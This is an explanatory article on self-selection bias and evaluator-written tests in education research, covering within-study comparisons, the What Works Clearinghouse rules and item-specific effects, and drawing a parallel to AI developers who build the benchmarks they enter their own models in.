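# Self-selected groups and evaluator-written tests in education, and what they imply for AI developers' own benchmarks

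## What can go wrong when a taught group is compared with an untaught one?

To evaluate an education programme, such as a reading scheme or an after-school class, researchers usually test pupils who received it (the treatment group) and pupils who did not (the comparison group), and credit the programme with the difference between the two average scores. Two faults can make that difference too large. If pupils or their families decided who joined (self-selection), the joiners may have been stronger from the start. The evaluators may also have written the test themselves, around what the programme covers. The *Procedures and Standards Handbook, Version 5.0* of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US federal body that has reviewed education research since 2002, deals with both faults.

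AI companies make a similar comparison when they rank their models against rivals' on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions with known answers or software faults to repair, with rules for scoring the results. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 public coding benchmarks in the documents that six companies published with their models in the year to October 2026. In 24 of them, the task specifies in advance what the model must achieve, and the grading checks whether it did. According to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), companies advertise with the scores and users choose models by them. *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, lists benchmark creators and commercial model developers as separate parties, but one company can be both. In such a developer-built benchmark, the company picks the tasks, writes the scoring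 rules and enters its own model, much like a school that runs a special class and also sets the exam that compares its pupils with everyone else's. How similar the two cases are depends on what goes wrong in the classroom.

### Effect sizes

Tests differ in length and marking, so researchers usually report the difference between two groups as an effect size rather than in marks. The effect size is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores, which measures how widely pupils spread around the average. If the SD is 15 points and the treatment group averages 6 points more than the comparison group, the effect size is 0.4 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated pupil then does better than about 66 per cent of the comparison group. The What Works Clearinghouse relies on effect sizes to combine studies that used different tests.

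Expressing two results in standard deviations (SD) does not make them comparable. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) draws on 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Depending on the study, a gain of one word per minute in reading speed was equivalent to anywhere from 0.03 to 0.55 SD. On tests that researchers had designed, one extra correct answer was equivalent to between 0.08 and 0.80 SD. This is partly because the gain is divided by the spread of scores in the group tested. Where many children score zero, that spread can be very small, which makes the same gain look bigger. A programme with an effect of 0.3 SD on one test has therefore not necessarily taught more than a programme with an effect of 0.2 SD on another.

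### The score nobody can observe

Researchers want to know how the taught pupils would have scored without the programme. They cannot observe this, because those pupils did receive it, so they use the comparison group's scores as an estimate.

Schneider, Carnoy and colleagues (2007), in *Estimating Causal Effects Using Experimental and Observational Designs*, give the standard account, which they take from the statistician Donald Rubin. Every pupil has two possible scores: Yt, the score after the programme, and Yc, the score without it. The effect on that pupil is Yt − Yc, but researchers can observe only one of the two. A physicist can get round this by exposing the same object to both conditions in turn, or by using two objects that are identical for all practical purposes. Pupils, however, get older between conditions and remember the first when they meet the second, and even identical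 twins differ in what they know and how hard they try. Education researchers therefore compare group averages instead. The comparison pupils are usually taught too, in ordinary lessons or under some other scheme, and the effect is always relative to that.

With averages, the gap that a study reports is

*observed gap = average Yt of the taught − average Yc of the untaught.*

Now subtract and add back the missing quantity, the average Yc of the taught:

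*observed gap = (average Yt of the taught − average Yc of the taught) + (average Yc of the taught − average Yc of the untaught).*

The first bracket is the effect of the programme on those who took it. The second is selection bias, the gap that would have existed between the groups without the programme. This split is algebra, so it holds without any assumptions about pupils or schools, but the two averages alone cannot show the size of each bracket. A gap of 0.5 SD could come from an excellent programme with evenly matched groups, a useless programme whose pupils would have been 0.5 SD ahead anyway, or a slightly harmful programme whose pupils would have been 0.6 SD ahead without it.

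Researchers can sometimes measure the second bracket, selection bias, directly. *Lurking inferential monsters?* (Weidmann, 2020) compared control pupils from randomised trials in schools with pupils from outside the trials. Neither group had received the programme, so any difference between them was selection bias. Across 42 such comparisons, the bias was small on average once the outside pupils were matched to the control pupils on their records.

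### What a lottery does, and what a pretest does

If chance alone decides which applicants get a place, ambition, parental help, earlier knowledge and everything nobody thought to measure tend to be spread evenly between winners and losers. Over many draws, the winners' average Yc equals the losers', so the second bracket is zero. The What Works Clearinghouse accepts volunteers if researchers recruit them before drawing lots, although the result then describes the kind of pupil who volunteers.

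A lottery makes the two groups alike only on average, so any single draw leaves some gap by luck. With *n* pupils on each side, the typical size of that gap is √(2/*n*) SD, which is about 0.28 SD for two groups of 25 and about 0.07 SD for two groups of 400. Schneider and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical methods account for such chance differences. The methods do this by attaching a wide margin of error, so a lottery for one classroom, though fair, is far too small to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

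Often a lottery is out of the question, and researchers fall back on a pretest: they test both groups before the programme begins and compare how much each has gained by the end. To see what this achieves, split selection bias in two:

*selection bias at the end = gap at the start + difference in how much the groups would have grown anyway.*

A pretest measures the gap between the two groups at the start, but not any difference in how fast they would learn without the extra teaching. Pupils who sign up for extra teaching would probably learn faster than the others even without it.

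In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a chapter in a 1963 handbook of research on teaching, Campbell and Stanley called this problem selection–maturation interaction. They gave the example of early studies which found that pupils who took Latin gained slightly more English vocabulary than pupils who did not. The Latin may have helped, or the pupils who chose it may have been the ones whose vocabulary was already growing faster every year. Even identical pretest scores could not show which explanation was right. Campbell and Stanley proposed checking scores from several earlier years to see whether the Latin pupils' vocabulary had been growing faster before the lessons began.

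At the naval academy in Annapolis, a class that took a psychology course rose from 43.26 to 51.42 on a questionnaire about confidence in social situations, while a comparison class barely moved, from 55.82 to 56.78. The larger gain may not be due to the course, because the comparison class started above where the taught class finished. The taught students may simply have been going through a stage that the others had already passed.

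Campbell and Stanley thought the strength of a study with a pretest and unequal groups depended on how the taught group was chosen. If a researcher has two existing classrooms and can choose freely which one gets the programme, the study may come close to a true experiment. If the pupils sought the programme out, the design is "much weaker". They still thought it worth having because it can often rule out an effect. If keen volunteers gain no more than other pupils, the programme probably does little.

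### When the trouble is in the test

The algebra above holds whatever the score Y measures. If a lottery filled the places and the evaluators wrote the test, the trial gives a sound estimate of the programme's effect on that test. The estimate can still mislead readers who take it for an effect on reading or mathematics.

The What Works Clearinghouse rejects tests that it considers "overaligned" with a programme, meaning that they give one group an unfair advantage. Its example is a test built on reading passages or vocabulary that only the treatment group has met. Those pupils score higher because they recognise the material, and the advantage would disappear on a different test of the same skill. Familiarity with the question format can have the same effect. The Clearinghouse makes an exception for material that has to be taught, such as the alphabet. Nobody can recite the alphabet without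 having learned it, so a test of it is fair to a programme that teaches it, whereas reading comprehension does not require any particular set of passages. The handbook leaves the leaders of each review team to judge which material qualifies for this exception.

On average, programmes show larger effects on tests written by people with a stake in the programme, who know what it covers. But a test's authorship doesn't determine its content. An evaluator-written test may be broad, and an independent test, written by people with no stake, may happen to match the programme closely.

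Epidemiologists call the two faults confounding and measurement bias. In the scheme that *Assessing risk of bias* sets out for both observational studies and randomised trials, confounding occurs when the treatment and the outcome share a cause. Ambition is such a cause if it leads a pupil both to join the class and to do well in the exam. Measurement bias can occur when the treatment itself influences how the outcome is measured. An over-aligned test has this fault, because a right answer may reflect a remembered exercise for pupils from the class, while for the others it reflects the skill. Education researchers use "selection bias" for the second bracket of the identity, a usage that *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, calls a common confusion. Epidemiologists class differences between the groups at the outset as confounding, and keep "selection bias" for distortions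 in who enters a study or its analysis. Assigning pupils by lottery removes the confounding but not the measurement bias.

### An invented example

Suppose a school offers a special class in mathematics, and the pupils who volunteer are already 0.4 SD ahead of those who do not. Over the year, the class raises their broad mathematical skill by 0.1 SD. The evaluators write their own test, and some of its questions use methods that only the class covered, which adds another 0.3 SD to the volunteers' lead. The observed gap is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil from the class scores above 79 per cent of the comparison group. The gain in broad skill alone would put an average pupil above 54 per cent.

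| Study | Head start | Broad skill | Class-only content | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 SD |
| Pretest, evaluators' test | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 SD |
| Lottery among volunteers, evaluators' test | 0 on average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 SD |
| Independent test only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 SD |
| Lottery and independent test | 0 on average | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 SD |

The lottery with the evaluators' test is the worrying row because a reader who checks only whether the researchers drew lots would accept it, even though it overstates the gain in broad skill by a factor of four. An independent test without a lottery is slightly less accurate.

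The pretest row also optimistically assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the class. If the volunteers would have pulled a further 0.1 SD ahead during the year anyway, the pretest study reports 0.5 SD, while the lottery study still reports 0.4. Campbell and Stanley warned against another use of the pretest, which is to match each volunteer with an untaught pupil who had the same score instead of comparing gains. An untaught pupil who scores as high as a volunteer is usually above the untaught group's average, partly through luck, and will tend to fall back towards that average on the next test. If the volunteers start 0.4 SD ahead on average, and pretest and final scores correlate at 0.8, this effect alone leaves the volunteers (1 − 0.8) × 0.4 = 0.08 SD ahead of their matches.

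The addition works only if every test has the same spread of scores. In practice, switching to an independent test changes both the questions and the spread that the score difference is divided by, so subtracting one published effect size from another does not isolate over-alignment.

The What Works Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) allows reviewers to treat a result in mathematics as a main finding only if it comes from an independent test. The lottery study did not use one, so its result would count only as a supplementary finding. The study with an independent test but no lottery would fail because its groups began 0.4 SD apart, and the limit is 0.25.

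## How much does it matter that pupils choose the class themselves?

Researchers can measure selection bias when they already have a lottery to check against. They take a finished randomised trial, keep its treatment group and set aside the control group that the lottery produced. In its place they put pupils from outside the trial, for example from other schools in the same country, and estimate the programme's effect again. This is a within-study comparison. The treatment group appears in both estimates, so it cancels out:

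*bias = (treatment group − outsiders) − (treatment group − control group) = control group − outsiders,*

where each name stands for that group's average score. What remains is the gap between two untreated groups. Researchers then adjust for what they know about the pupils, such as earlier test scores, and see how much of the bias goes away. Evaluators who have no lottery make the same adjustments but cannot check them.

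The earliest comparisons of this sort, in the 1980s, dealt with job training for adults, and the adjusted estimates mostly failed to match the trials. It was hard to know whether the way people had entered the programme caused the mismatch, because the outsiders also often lived in other places and took different versions of the test at different times.

### Students who chose between two lessons

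Shadish, Clark and Steiner, in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?* (2008), dealt with this problem by randomising twice. They used randomly chosen birth months to split 445 undergraduates from introductory psychology classes at an American university into two groups. In the first group, of 235 students, they randomly assigned 119 to a mathematics lesson and 116 to a vocabulary lesson. The other 210 students chose their own lesson, with 79 choosing mathematics and 131 vocabulary. Students from both groups attended the same sessions, where the trainers read from a script, and took the same test in both subjects, so the groups differed only in whether students had been assigned a lesson or had chosen it.

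Each lesson lasted about 15 minutes and covered either five rules of algebra or 50 difficult words. The effect of the mathematics lesson was how much better its students scored than the vocabulary students on the mathematics questions. The effect of the vocabulary lesson was calculated the same way, using the vocabulary questions.

| Lead in points | Chance decided | Students chose | Students chose, full adjustment | Students chose, adjustment for sex, age, marital status and race |
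|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 18) | 4.01 | 5.01 | 3.85 | 4.84 |
| Vocabulary (out of 30) | 8.25 | 9.00 | 8.21 | 8.77 |

Choice made the mathematics lesson look 25 per cent more effective than it was and the vocabulary lesson 9 per cent more effective. Judging by the paper's standard errors, scores within a group had an SD of about 3.9 points in mathematics and 3.6 in vocabulary, so the bias was roughly 0.26 SD in mathematics and 0.21 SD in vocabulary. The lessons' effects were very large, at about 1 SD and 2.3 SD respectively, no doubt partly because half the test questions had already appeared in the lessons. But the pupils who chose their lesson and those who were assigned one took the same test, so the repeated questions do not spoil the comparison between the two groups.

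The percentages make the bias look more certain than it is. Shadish and colleagues call the evidence for any difference between the two halves "borderline". In mathematics the difference was 1.00 point, with a standard error of about 0.65, so chance could easily have produced it.

Before the lessons, the researchers collected 25 background measures, including tests of vocabulary and arithmetic, college entrance scores, grades, personality and anxiety about mathematics. They also asked how much each student liked mathematics and literature. Their full adjustment was an ordinary regression, which predicts the final score from the background measures and which lesson a student took. In effect, it compares students who were alike in other respects. It removed 84 per cent of the bias in mathematics and 94 per cent in vocabulary, leaving about 0.04 and 0.01 SD. They also compared students with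 similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely a student with a given background is to choose vocabulary. Eight versions of this method removed 74 per cent of the bias on average.

A trait causes bias only if it is related to both the choice and the final score. The arithmetic pretest correlated at 0.45 with the final mathematics score but at only −0.09 with choosing vocabulary. The corresponding figures for college entrance scores were 0.42 and 0.03. Preferring literature to mathematics was related to both, correlating at −0.43 with the mathematics score and 0.39 with choosing vocabulary. The students seem to have chosen by taste more than by ability, and the questions about taste probably accounted for much of the bias that the adjustment removed.

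When the adjustment used only sex, age, marital status and race, it removed 17 per cent of the bias in mathematics and 30 per cent in vocabulary. One version made the mathematics estimate slightly worse than no adjustment. After the adjustment, the groups matched well on those four characteristics, so a researcher who had collected nothing else would have had no warning that they still differed on many other measures.

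In a comment published with the work of Shadish and colleagues, the statisticians Roderick Little, Qi Long and Xihong Lin called the study "more of a classroom exercise" than a test of a real programme. It offered students an unusual choice, between algebra and vocabulary lessons of the same length. The researchers deliberately left out the option of no lesson because it might have attracted students who wanted to finish early. A pupil who signs up for a special class chooses extra work over none, and ambition probably matters more in that decision than in a choice between two subjects. Real programmes also lose participants, but only five of the 450 students who signed up for this study failed to finish.

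Little and his co-authors also asked whether people gain more from a lesson they would have chosen. Such a benefit would be real but would apply only to volunteers. Before adjustment, the mathematics lesson seemed to add 5.58 points for students who preferred it and 3.69 for the others, but the margin of error was wide. After adjustment, the figures were 3.97 and 4.05, with no sign of an extra benefit for students who preferred the lesson.

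### Schools that chose a programme

Weidmann and his co-author Luke Miratrix studied 14 trials of real programmes in English primary schools, ranging from one-to-one mathematics tutoring to chess lessons. The trials came from the archive of the Education Endowment Foundation, which commissions experiments in English schools. For pupils outside the trials, they used a national database of pupils in publicly funded schools, which included results in mathematics, reading and writing at the end of primary school.

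Without any adjustment, pupils in the trials' control groups scored on average 0.15 SD below pupils in schools outside the trials. Simply comparing programme schools with the rest of the country would therefore have made the programmes look worse than they were. Weidmann and Miratrix then paired each trial school with a similar school outside the trials, using pupils' test results from four years earlier and the school's past results, staffing, budget, latest inspection and neighbourhood poverty. The average bias fell to −0.01 SD. Ignoring direction, the bias was typically 0.03 SD, and none of the 42 estimates was larger than 0.11 SD.

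Those last two figures describe the underlying bias after a statistical model has removed the effect of chance. The estimates from individual comparisons varied more, with a spread of about 0.07 SD, but chance alone produced about the same spread in simulations with no bias.

In *Experimental education research*, Sims, Anders and colleagues cite four more comparisons involving school programmes, in which the typical bias was also small, at 0.01 SD. The researchers in those comparisons followed programme schools and other schools over several years, and checked whether the programme schools departed further from their earlier trend than the other schools did from theirs. Sims and colleagues conclude that education needs more evaluations without lotteries. A bias of 0.03 SD is small beside the uncertainty in a typical school trial, whose 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.24 SD wide.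 Existing records can also supply far more pupils than a trial can recruit.

However, the same paper puts the average effect in such trials at 0.04 SD on broad tests. A bias of 0.03 SD could make an effect of that size look almost twice as large or close to zero. Matching of this quality can distinguish an effect of 0.3 SD from no effect, but it cannot rank programmes whose effects differ by a few hundredths of an SD.

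The English results also depend on whether schools or pupils chose the programme. When a whole school adopts a programme, keen and reluctant pupils enter it together, and the school's past results describe the intake fairly well. Sims and colleagues, including Weidmann, limit their conclusion to selection by schools and write that selection by pupils is "considerably harder to control for without randomisation".

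Selection within a school can also make a programme look harmful. In England's National Tutoring Programme, schools decided which pupils got tutors. The National Foundation for Educational Research found that progress was lower, and in some cases possibly negative, on two of the programme's routes in its second year. According to Schools Week's *We can't judge tuition based on the NFER's new report alone*, the researchers thought selection bias was a more likely explanation than lost learning. They could not fully account for why schools picked those pupils or how well the pupils had been doing beforehand. If teachers send the pupils they are most worried about, those pupils may still be behind their classmates afterwards, even if the tutoring helped.

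### Pupils who applied to a different school

Researchers can use early college high schools in North Carolina to test how much selection by pupils and families matters. These are small schools, mostly on college campuses, where pupils can earn up to two years of college credit for free. Pupils choose whether to apply, and schools with too many applicants often hold a lottery.

Unlu, Lauen and colleagues (2021), in *Can Quasi-Experimental Evaluations That Rely on State Longitudinal Data Systems Replicate Experimental Results?*, used lotteries at 19 of these schools, with 3,473 applicants. They compared the winners first with the losers and then with pupils who had not entered the lotteries. In middle school, the winners' reading scores had averaged 0.31 SD above the state average, while the other pupils in the state were at −0.02. The researchers tried five methods of adjusting for differences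 between the groups, and the ranges below cover all five. They had middle-school test scores and records of attendance, family poverty and similar factors, but nothing on parents' involvement or what the family thought of college.

| Effect in SD | Lottery | Whole state, no adjustment | Whole state, adjusted | Same middle schools, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English test | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
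| College entrance test (ACT) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Absences | −0.16 | −0.33 | −0.17 to −0.18 | −0.21 to −0.24 |
| Repeating ninth grade | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.03 to −0.06 | −0.06 to −0.07 |
| On track for college | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Graduating within five years | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

On the English test, selection accounted for about five-sixths of the unadjusted lead over pupils in the rest of the state. Adjustment removed nearly all of the part due to selection, and ordinary regression worked about as well as more elaborate matching. This is encouraging because these pupils had chosen to apply and the researchers had only administrative records.

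Adjusting for pupils' records worked best for English, the entrance test and absences, where middle school supplied an earlier measure of the same thing or something close to it. Graduation has no earlier measure, because a pupil finishes high school only once. On graduation and repeating a year, the adjusted comparisons showed early colleges doing slightly better than ordinary schools, while the lottery showed them doing slightly worse, by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. Unlu and colleagues suggest that motivation or support from parents, which the records missed, could explain why the remaining errors generally favoured the early colleges.

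On five of the six outcomes, comparing applicants with pupils from the same middle schools gave a worse answer than comparing them with pupils statewide, although it sounds more careful. Unlu and colleagues point out that the same-school method compares applicants with classmates who had much the same schooling but did not apply. Those classmates may match the applicants on test scores but differ in ambition. The statewide pool also included pupils in counties with no early college, some of whom would probably have applied if there had been one nearby.

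### Pupils who kept using the software

With educational software, pupils often select themselves after the programme has begun. A school gives everyone an account, some pupils practise every week while most rarely log in, and the maker reports results for the ones who practised.

Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) collects several such cases. Researchers at Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, reported an effect of 0.26 SD from a study of 99 school districts. Studies of three other products, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, reported 0.20, 0.22 and 0.14 SD. All four figures apply only to pupils who used the product as recommended. Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes a week, and 4.7 per cent of the pupils did that much. Holt says the share was similarly low for the other products. *The solution for the ‘other 95 percent’ to learn math* (Horn, 2024),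 a reply to Holt, accepts the figures and calls the pattern "stunning—and depressing".

If the software caused the whole 0.26 SD gain and the remaining pupils gained nothing, the average gain per pupil with an account would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 SD. A school that buys accounts for everyone should expect a gain closer to 0.012 SD than to the advertised figure.

The software may not have caused the 0.26 SD difference either. Suppose it teaches nothing, diligence follows a bell curve, and the most diligent 4.7 per cent of pupils are the ones who use it as recommended. Those pupils would be about 2.2 SD more diligent than the rest on average. If diligence has a correlation of 0.12 with the final test score and none with earlier scores, the users will finish 2.2 × 0.12 = 0.26 SD ahead. Comparing them with pupils who had the same earlier scores would not reduce this lead. When the treatment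 group is a small, extreme slice of the pupils, a weak link between diligence and progress is therefore enough to produce a sizeable apparent effect.

Making progress can also lead pupils to use a program more. A researcher Holt interviewed had watched a pupil click each answer in turn because she did not understand the word "isolate" in the question and the program gave her no way to look it up. Pupils who struggle like this are likely to give up, so the regular users tend to be those who are succeeding.

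When a lottery decides which pupils are offered accounts, researchers can avoid self-selection bias by comparing everyone who was offered one with everyone who was not. Unlu and colleagues did this with the early colleges, so their treatment group included pupils who won a place but never enrolled. This method measures the effect of the offer, which is usually smaller than the effect on pupils who take it up. If researchers instead count only the winners who practised, the bias returns, because they cannot identify the losers who would have practised just as hard.

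It is unclear how much of the reported gains comes from selection. Education Next cites a study of another product, Zearn, in Washington, DC, in which the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in richer areas. The Khan Academy study found no particular pattern of that kind. In the DreamBox study, differences in usage had more to do with teachers and schools than with pupils' preferences. If that is typical, adjusting for earlier scores may remove more of the bias than in the invented case above. Korbey (2025), also in Education Next, reports that teachers struggle to find time for practice because they have more than two dozen standards to cover in each grade, so some of the low usage may be due to a lack of time. Practice does help people learn, so part of the gain is probably real.

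### What earlier scores can remove

A second pretest, taken a year before the first, shows whether the gap between two groups is already growing. Suppose volunteers were 0.3 SD ahead of other pupils a year before a class began, were 0.4 SD ahead when it began, and would have been 0.5 SD ahead at the end without it. An evaluator who subtracts only the starting gap credits the class with 0.1 SD that it did not produce. With both pretests, the evaluator can extend the trend to 0.5 SD and remove the bias.

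This correction magnifies chance error in the pretests. The projected gap is twice the later gap minus the earlier one, so if the two pretests have independent chance errors of the same size, the error in the projection is √5, or about 2.2, times as large as in a single pretest. The correction also assumes that the old trend continues. If a pupil signs up because she has just decided to take mathematics seriously, her earlier scores won't reflect that decision.

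Unlu and colleagues summarise several studies of how well pretests remove selection bias. Hallberg and colleagues (2018) found in three within-study comparisons that one pretest removes much of the bias, that two should remove more, and that pretests combined with a wide range of other measures are likely to do best. Wong and colleagues (2017) reviewed 12 comparisons and found that a pretest can remove almost all the bias if it is closely related to both the outcome and the decision to join. Some bias remained where the groups' scores had already been growing at different rates, as Campbell and Stanley had feared with their Latin pupils.

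Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, pooled 39 within-study comparisons, 24 of them about academic achievement. They sorted the results by whether the researchers had used a pretest, a comparison group from the same area and a broad set of other background measures. With none of these, the bias averaged −0.34 SD and varied widely. With only a pretest, it averaged zero, but individual results had a spread of 0.15 SD. The spread matters more than the average to a reader who has only one study, because errors in other studies don't cancel the error in that one. With all three, the average was again zero and the spread fell to 0.06 SD, with every result between −0.12 and 0.09.

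These spreads include some chance variation, and each combination of safeguards came from a different set of studies, so the safeguards may not explain all of the difference between the spreads. Forecasts for the next study are also less certain. Zurovac and colleagues estimated that a study with all three safeguards would have a 69 per cent chance of coming within 0.10 SD of a trial's result under one statistical model and a 99 per cent chance under another.

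The right comparison group depends on how people enter the programme, so the advice to choose one from the same area need not conflict with the North Carolina results. When schools adopt a curriculum, nearby schools make a good comparison because they share many of the same conditions. In one such study, of a preschool mathematics curriculum, nearly all the reduction in bias came from local matching. But when individual pupils apply, their neighbours have often had the same opportunity and turned it down.

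The size of the claimed effect also matters. In the psychology experiment and the North Carolina schools, people's own choices created a false lead of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 SD on tests before any adjustment. If a class of volunteers finishes 0.3 SD ahead and nobody knows how its pupils were doing beforehand, the result is no evidence that the class taught them anything. If the groups had similar scores in the same subject over several years, and the researchers also know a good deal about the pupils' backgrounds and interests, most of a 0.3 SD lead is probably real. Researchers would still need a lottery to confirm a lead of 0.05 SD. They would also need one for a larger lead if the treatment group contains only the few pupils who kept going, because persistence may set those pupils apart in ways their earlier scores do not show.

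## Why do programmes look better on tests written by their evaluators?

Even when a lottery decides who joins a class, the size of the effect depends on the final test. In HuffPost, Robert Slavin, one of the researchers behind Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates American school programmes, described an analysis by Marta Pellegrini of the University of Florence. It covered every reading and mathematics study that the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted for review. Effects averaged 0.52 SD on tests made by researchers or developers and 0.19 SD on independent tests. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated pupil would score above 70 per cent of the comparison group on the first kind of test and above 58 per cent on the second.

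Those two averages come from partly different studies. Teams that write their own tests might also run smaller trials or supervise teachers more closely, in which case the test itself would matter less than it seems. Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin looked into this using 1,553 effect sizes from 373 Clearinghouse studies, covering reading, science and mathematics, and behaviour. According to EdCentral's summary, they sorted the tests into four types. Independent tests were "broad" if they covered achievement in a whole subject and "narrow" if they covered one element of it. The other two types were tests written by the study's authors and tests written by the programme's developer.

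After Wolf and Harbatkin adjusted for study quality and the nature of the programmes, tests by interested parties still showed larger effects than independent tests did. *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) reports a gap of 0.24 to 0.32 SD within the same study. Slavin's same-study comparisons gave larger gaps, of 0.48 SD in reading and 0.45 SD in mathematics.

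Comparisons within a single study are the most informative because the programme and the way of choosing pupils are the same for both tests. Self-selection would normally raise the treatment group's scores on both, so it can explain little of the gap between the two results. That gap is about as large as the false advantages that self-selection produced among the psychology students and the North Carolina applicants. It is also at least six times the average effect of 0.04 SD that Sims and colleagues reported on broad tests in English school trials.

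A gap of this size also makes it hard to compare programmes. Halpin and Gilbert (2024), in *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome*, cite one review of mathematics teaching and one of science teaching, in which effects were 0.30 and 0.27 SD larger on researchers' tests. In both reviews, the type of test was more closely related to the effect size than any other feature of the method, including whether the researchers had drawn lots. It also made more difference than the type of programme, which was what the reviews had set out to compare. A head teacher who picks the programme with the largest published effect may simply be picking the one with the most favourable test. (Effects are also larger in studies that developers commission, as Wolf, Morrison and colleagues found in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent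 Studies* (2020).)

### How a test comes to favour a programme

The most obvious reason is that evaluators' tests cover what the programme taught. Slavin's examples are a vocabulary test made up of the words the programme emphasised and a science test on the concepts in the experimental lessons.

Suppose a programme teaches 100 words. Without it, pupils would know 30 of them by the end of the year, and with it they know 70. On a 40-question test drawn from those 100 words, the comparison group averages 12 marks and the treatment group 28. If the 40 questions were drawn instead from the 10,000 words that a child of that age might meet in print, the treatment group would average only 0.16 of a mark more, because it knows 40 more of the 10,000. Both tests reflect the same gain of 40 words, but the first misleads anyone who reads it as a measure of general vocabulary.

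This can happen without any intention to cheat. Slavin pointed out that researchers often have strong opinions about what pupils should learn in a subject, and write tests based on those opinions. If only the treatment group's lessons were based on the same opinions, the comparison group is tested on material it wasn't taught.

Pupils can also score higher because they already know the format of the questions. Evaluators of a programme that uses computers may test pupils on computers, or ask for answers in the same format as the programme's exercises. In an earlier version of their paper, Gilbert and Soland (2024) looked for signs of this. Pupils who know the format should make fewer mistakes unrelated to the subject, so the questions should separate strong pupils from weak ones more sharply in the treatment group. On average, the questions separated them slightly less sharply there, and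 this measure did not explain the gap between the two kinds of test. Gilbert and Soland therefore found no sign of a general effect, though familiar formats may still matter in particular studies.

Evaluators may also choose questions on which they expect the programme to have a large effect. Suppose a programme improves results on the average question by 0.1 SD, and its effects on different questions have a spread of 0.2 SD, which is about what Gilbert and Soland found on researchers' tests. An evaluator who could identify the third of the questions with the largest effects, and used only those, would report about 0.32 SD, even though the programme was no better. If the evaluator's guesses correlated at only 0.5 with the true effects, the result would still be about 0.21 SD, twice the average for the full set. An AI developer could do the same by choosing benchmark tasks that suit its own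 model.

Gilbert and Soland think something like this is happening in education. If evaluators tried to choose responsive questions but could not perfectly predict which ones would be responsive, their tests would show effects that were larger on average and varied more from question to question. The data fit this pattern. The spread of effects between questions averaged 0.20 SD on researchers' tests and 0.10 SD on independent ones.

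Evaluators who write a test also choose how to score it. They can count correct answers or give some questions more weight, and they can correct for measurement error or leave it in. Gilbert, in *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, found that the weights matter much less than the correction. Random errors in the scores widen their spread, which makes the effect size smaller. The correction divides the effect size by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between pupils.

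In Gilbert and Soland's data, reliability averaged 0.75 on researchers' tests and 0.87 on independent ones. Without a correction for measurement error, a true effect of 0.30 SD would appear as 0.26 SD on researchers' tests and 0.28 SD on independent ones, so measurement error shrinks effects slightly more on researchers' tests. An evaluator who calculated both the corrected and uncorrected effects and published the larger would gain 0.04 SD, which is small compared with a gap of 0.24 SD or more. Readers often cannot make the correction themselves. In a survey of 112 outcomes from randomised trials that Gilbert and Soland cite, only 31 per cent had a reported reliability.

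A test can be reliable and valid and still be unfair. Slavin wrote his article after a colleague asked why Evidence for ESSA would not accept a researcher's test that was "reliable and valid". A reliable test gives the same pupil about the same score each time. A valid one, in the sense test manuals usually use, gives scores that correlate with scores on other tests of the subject. A test could rank pupils very well within each group and still give everyone in the treatment group ten extra marks. Slavin argued that a fair comparison needs a test of content that teachers in both groups were trying to teach.

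### Item-specific effects

Researchers can look for a test's bias towards a programme in the answers to individual questions, or items. If a programme improves a skill, pupils should do better on every question that depends on that skill. An item-specific effect is a change on one question beyond what the improvement in the skill would produce. Psychometricians, who study tests, call this differential item functioning, and they usually look for it to check whether a question is unfair to a group, such as girls or an ethnic group. Halpin and Gilbert applied the idea to treatment and comparison groups.

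The invented mathematics class from the start of this reference raised broad skill by 0.1 SD, and content taught only in the class added another 0.3 SD on the evaluators' test. Suppose that test had three questions, and only the third used a method the class had practised. We express the effect on each question as the rise in mathematical skill that would produce the same improvement on it.

| Question | Effect through broad skill | Item-specific effect | Total effect |
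|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 SD |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 SD |
| 3 (method practised in class) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 SD |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 SD |

Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, gives the general formula, which for a plain average is

*average effect across the questions = effect on the skill + average item-specific effect.*

On a new test with three different questions, the first term stays and the second may disappear, which would leave 0.1 SD.

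Halpin and Gilbert propose comparing the plain average with a second estimate that gives little or no weight to questions whose effects differ sharply from the rest. With enough pupils, this robust estimate approaches the most common effect. In the example it would be 0.1 SD, and its difference of 0.3 SD from the plain average would show how much the third question had distorted the result. They prove that, with a large enough sample, the robust estimate approaches the true effect on the skill if fewer than half the questions have item-specific effects.

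The robust estimate can go wrong if more questions favour the class. If two of the three used the method the class had practised, the effects would be 0.1, 1.0 and 1.0 SD. The plain average would be 0.7 SD and the robust estimate 1.0 SD, which is further from the truth. If all three questions used it, both estimates would be 1.0 SD. The robust estimate works best when only a few questions are unfair, and comparing it with the average cannot reveal that a test is unfair throughout.

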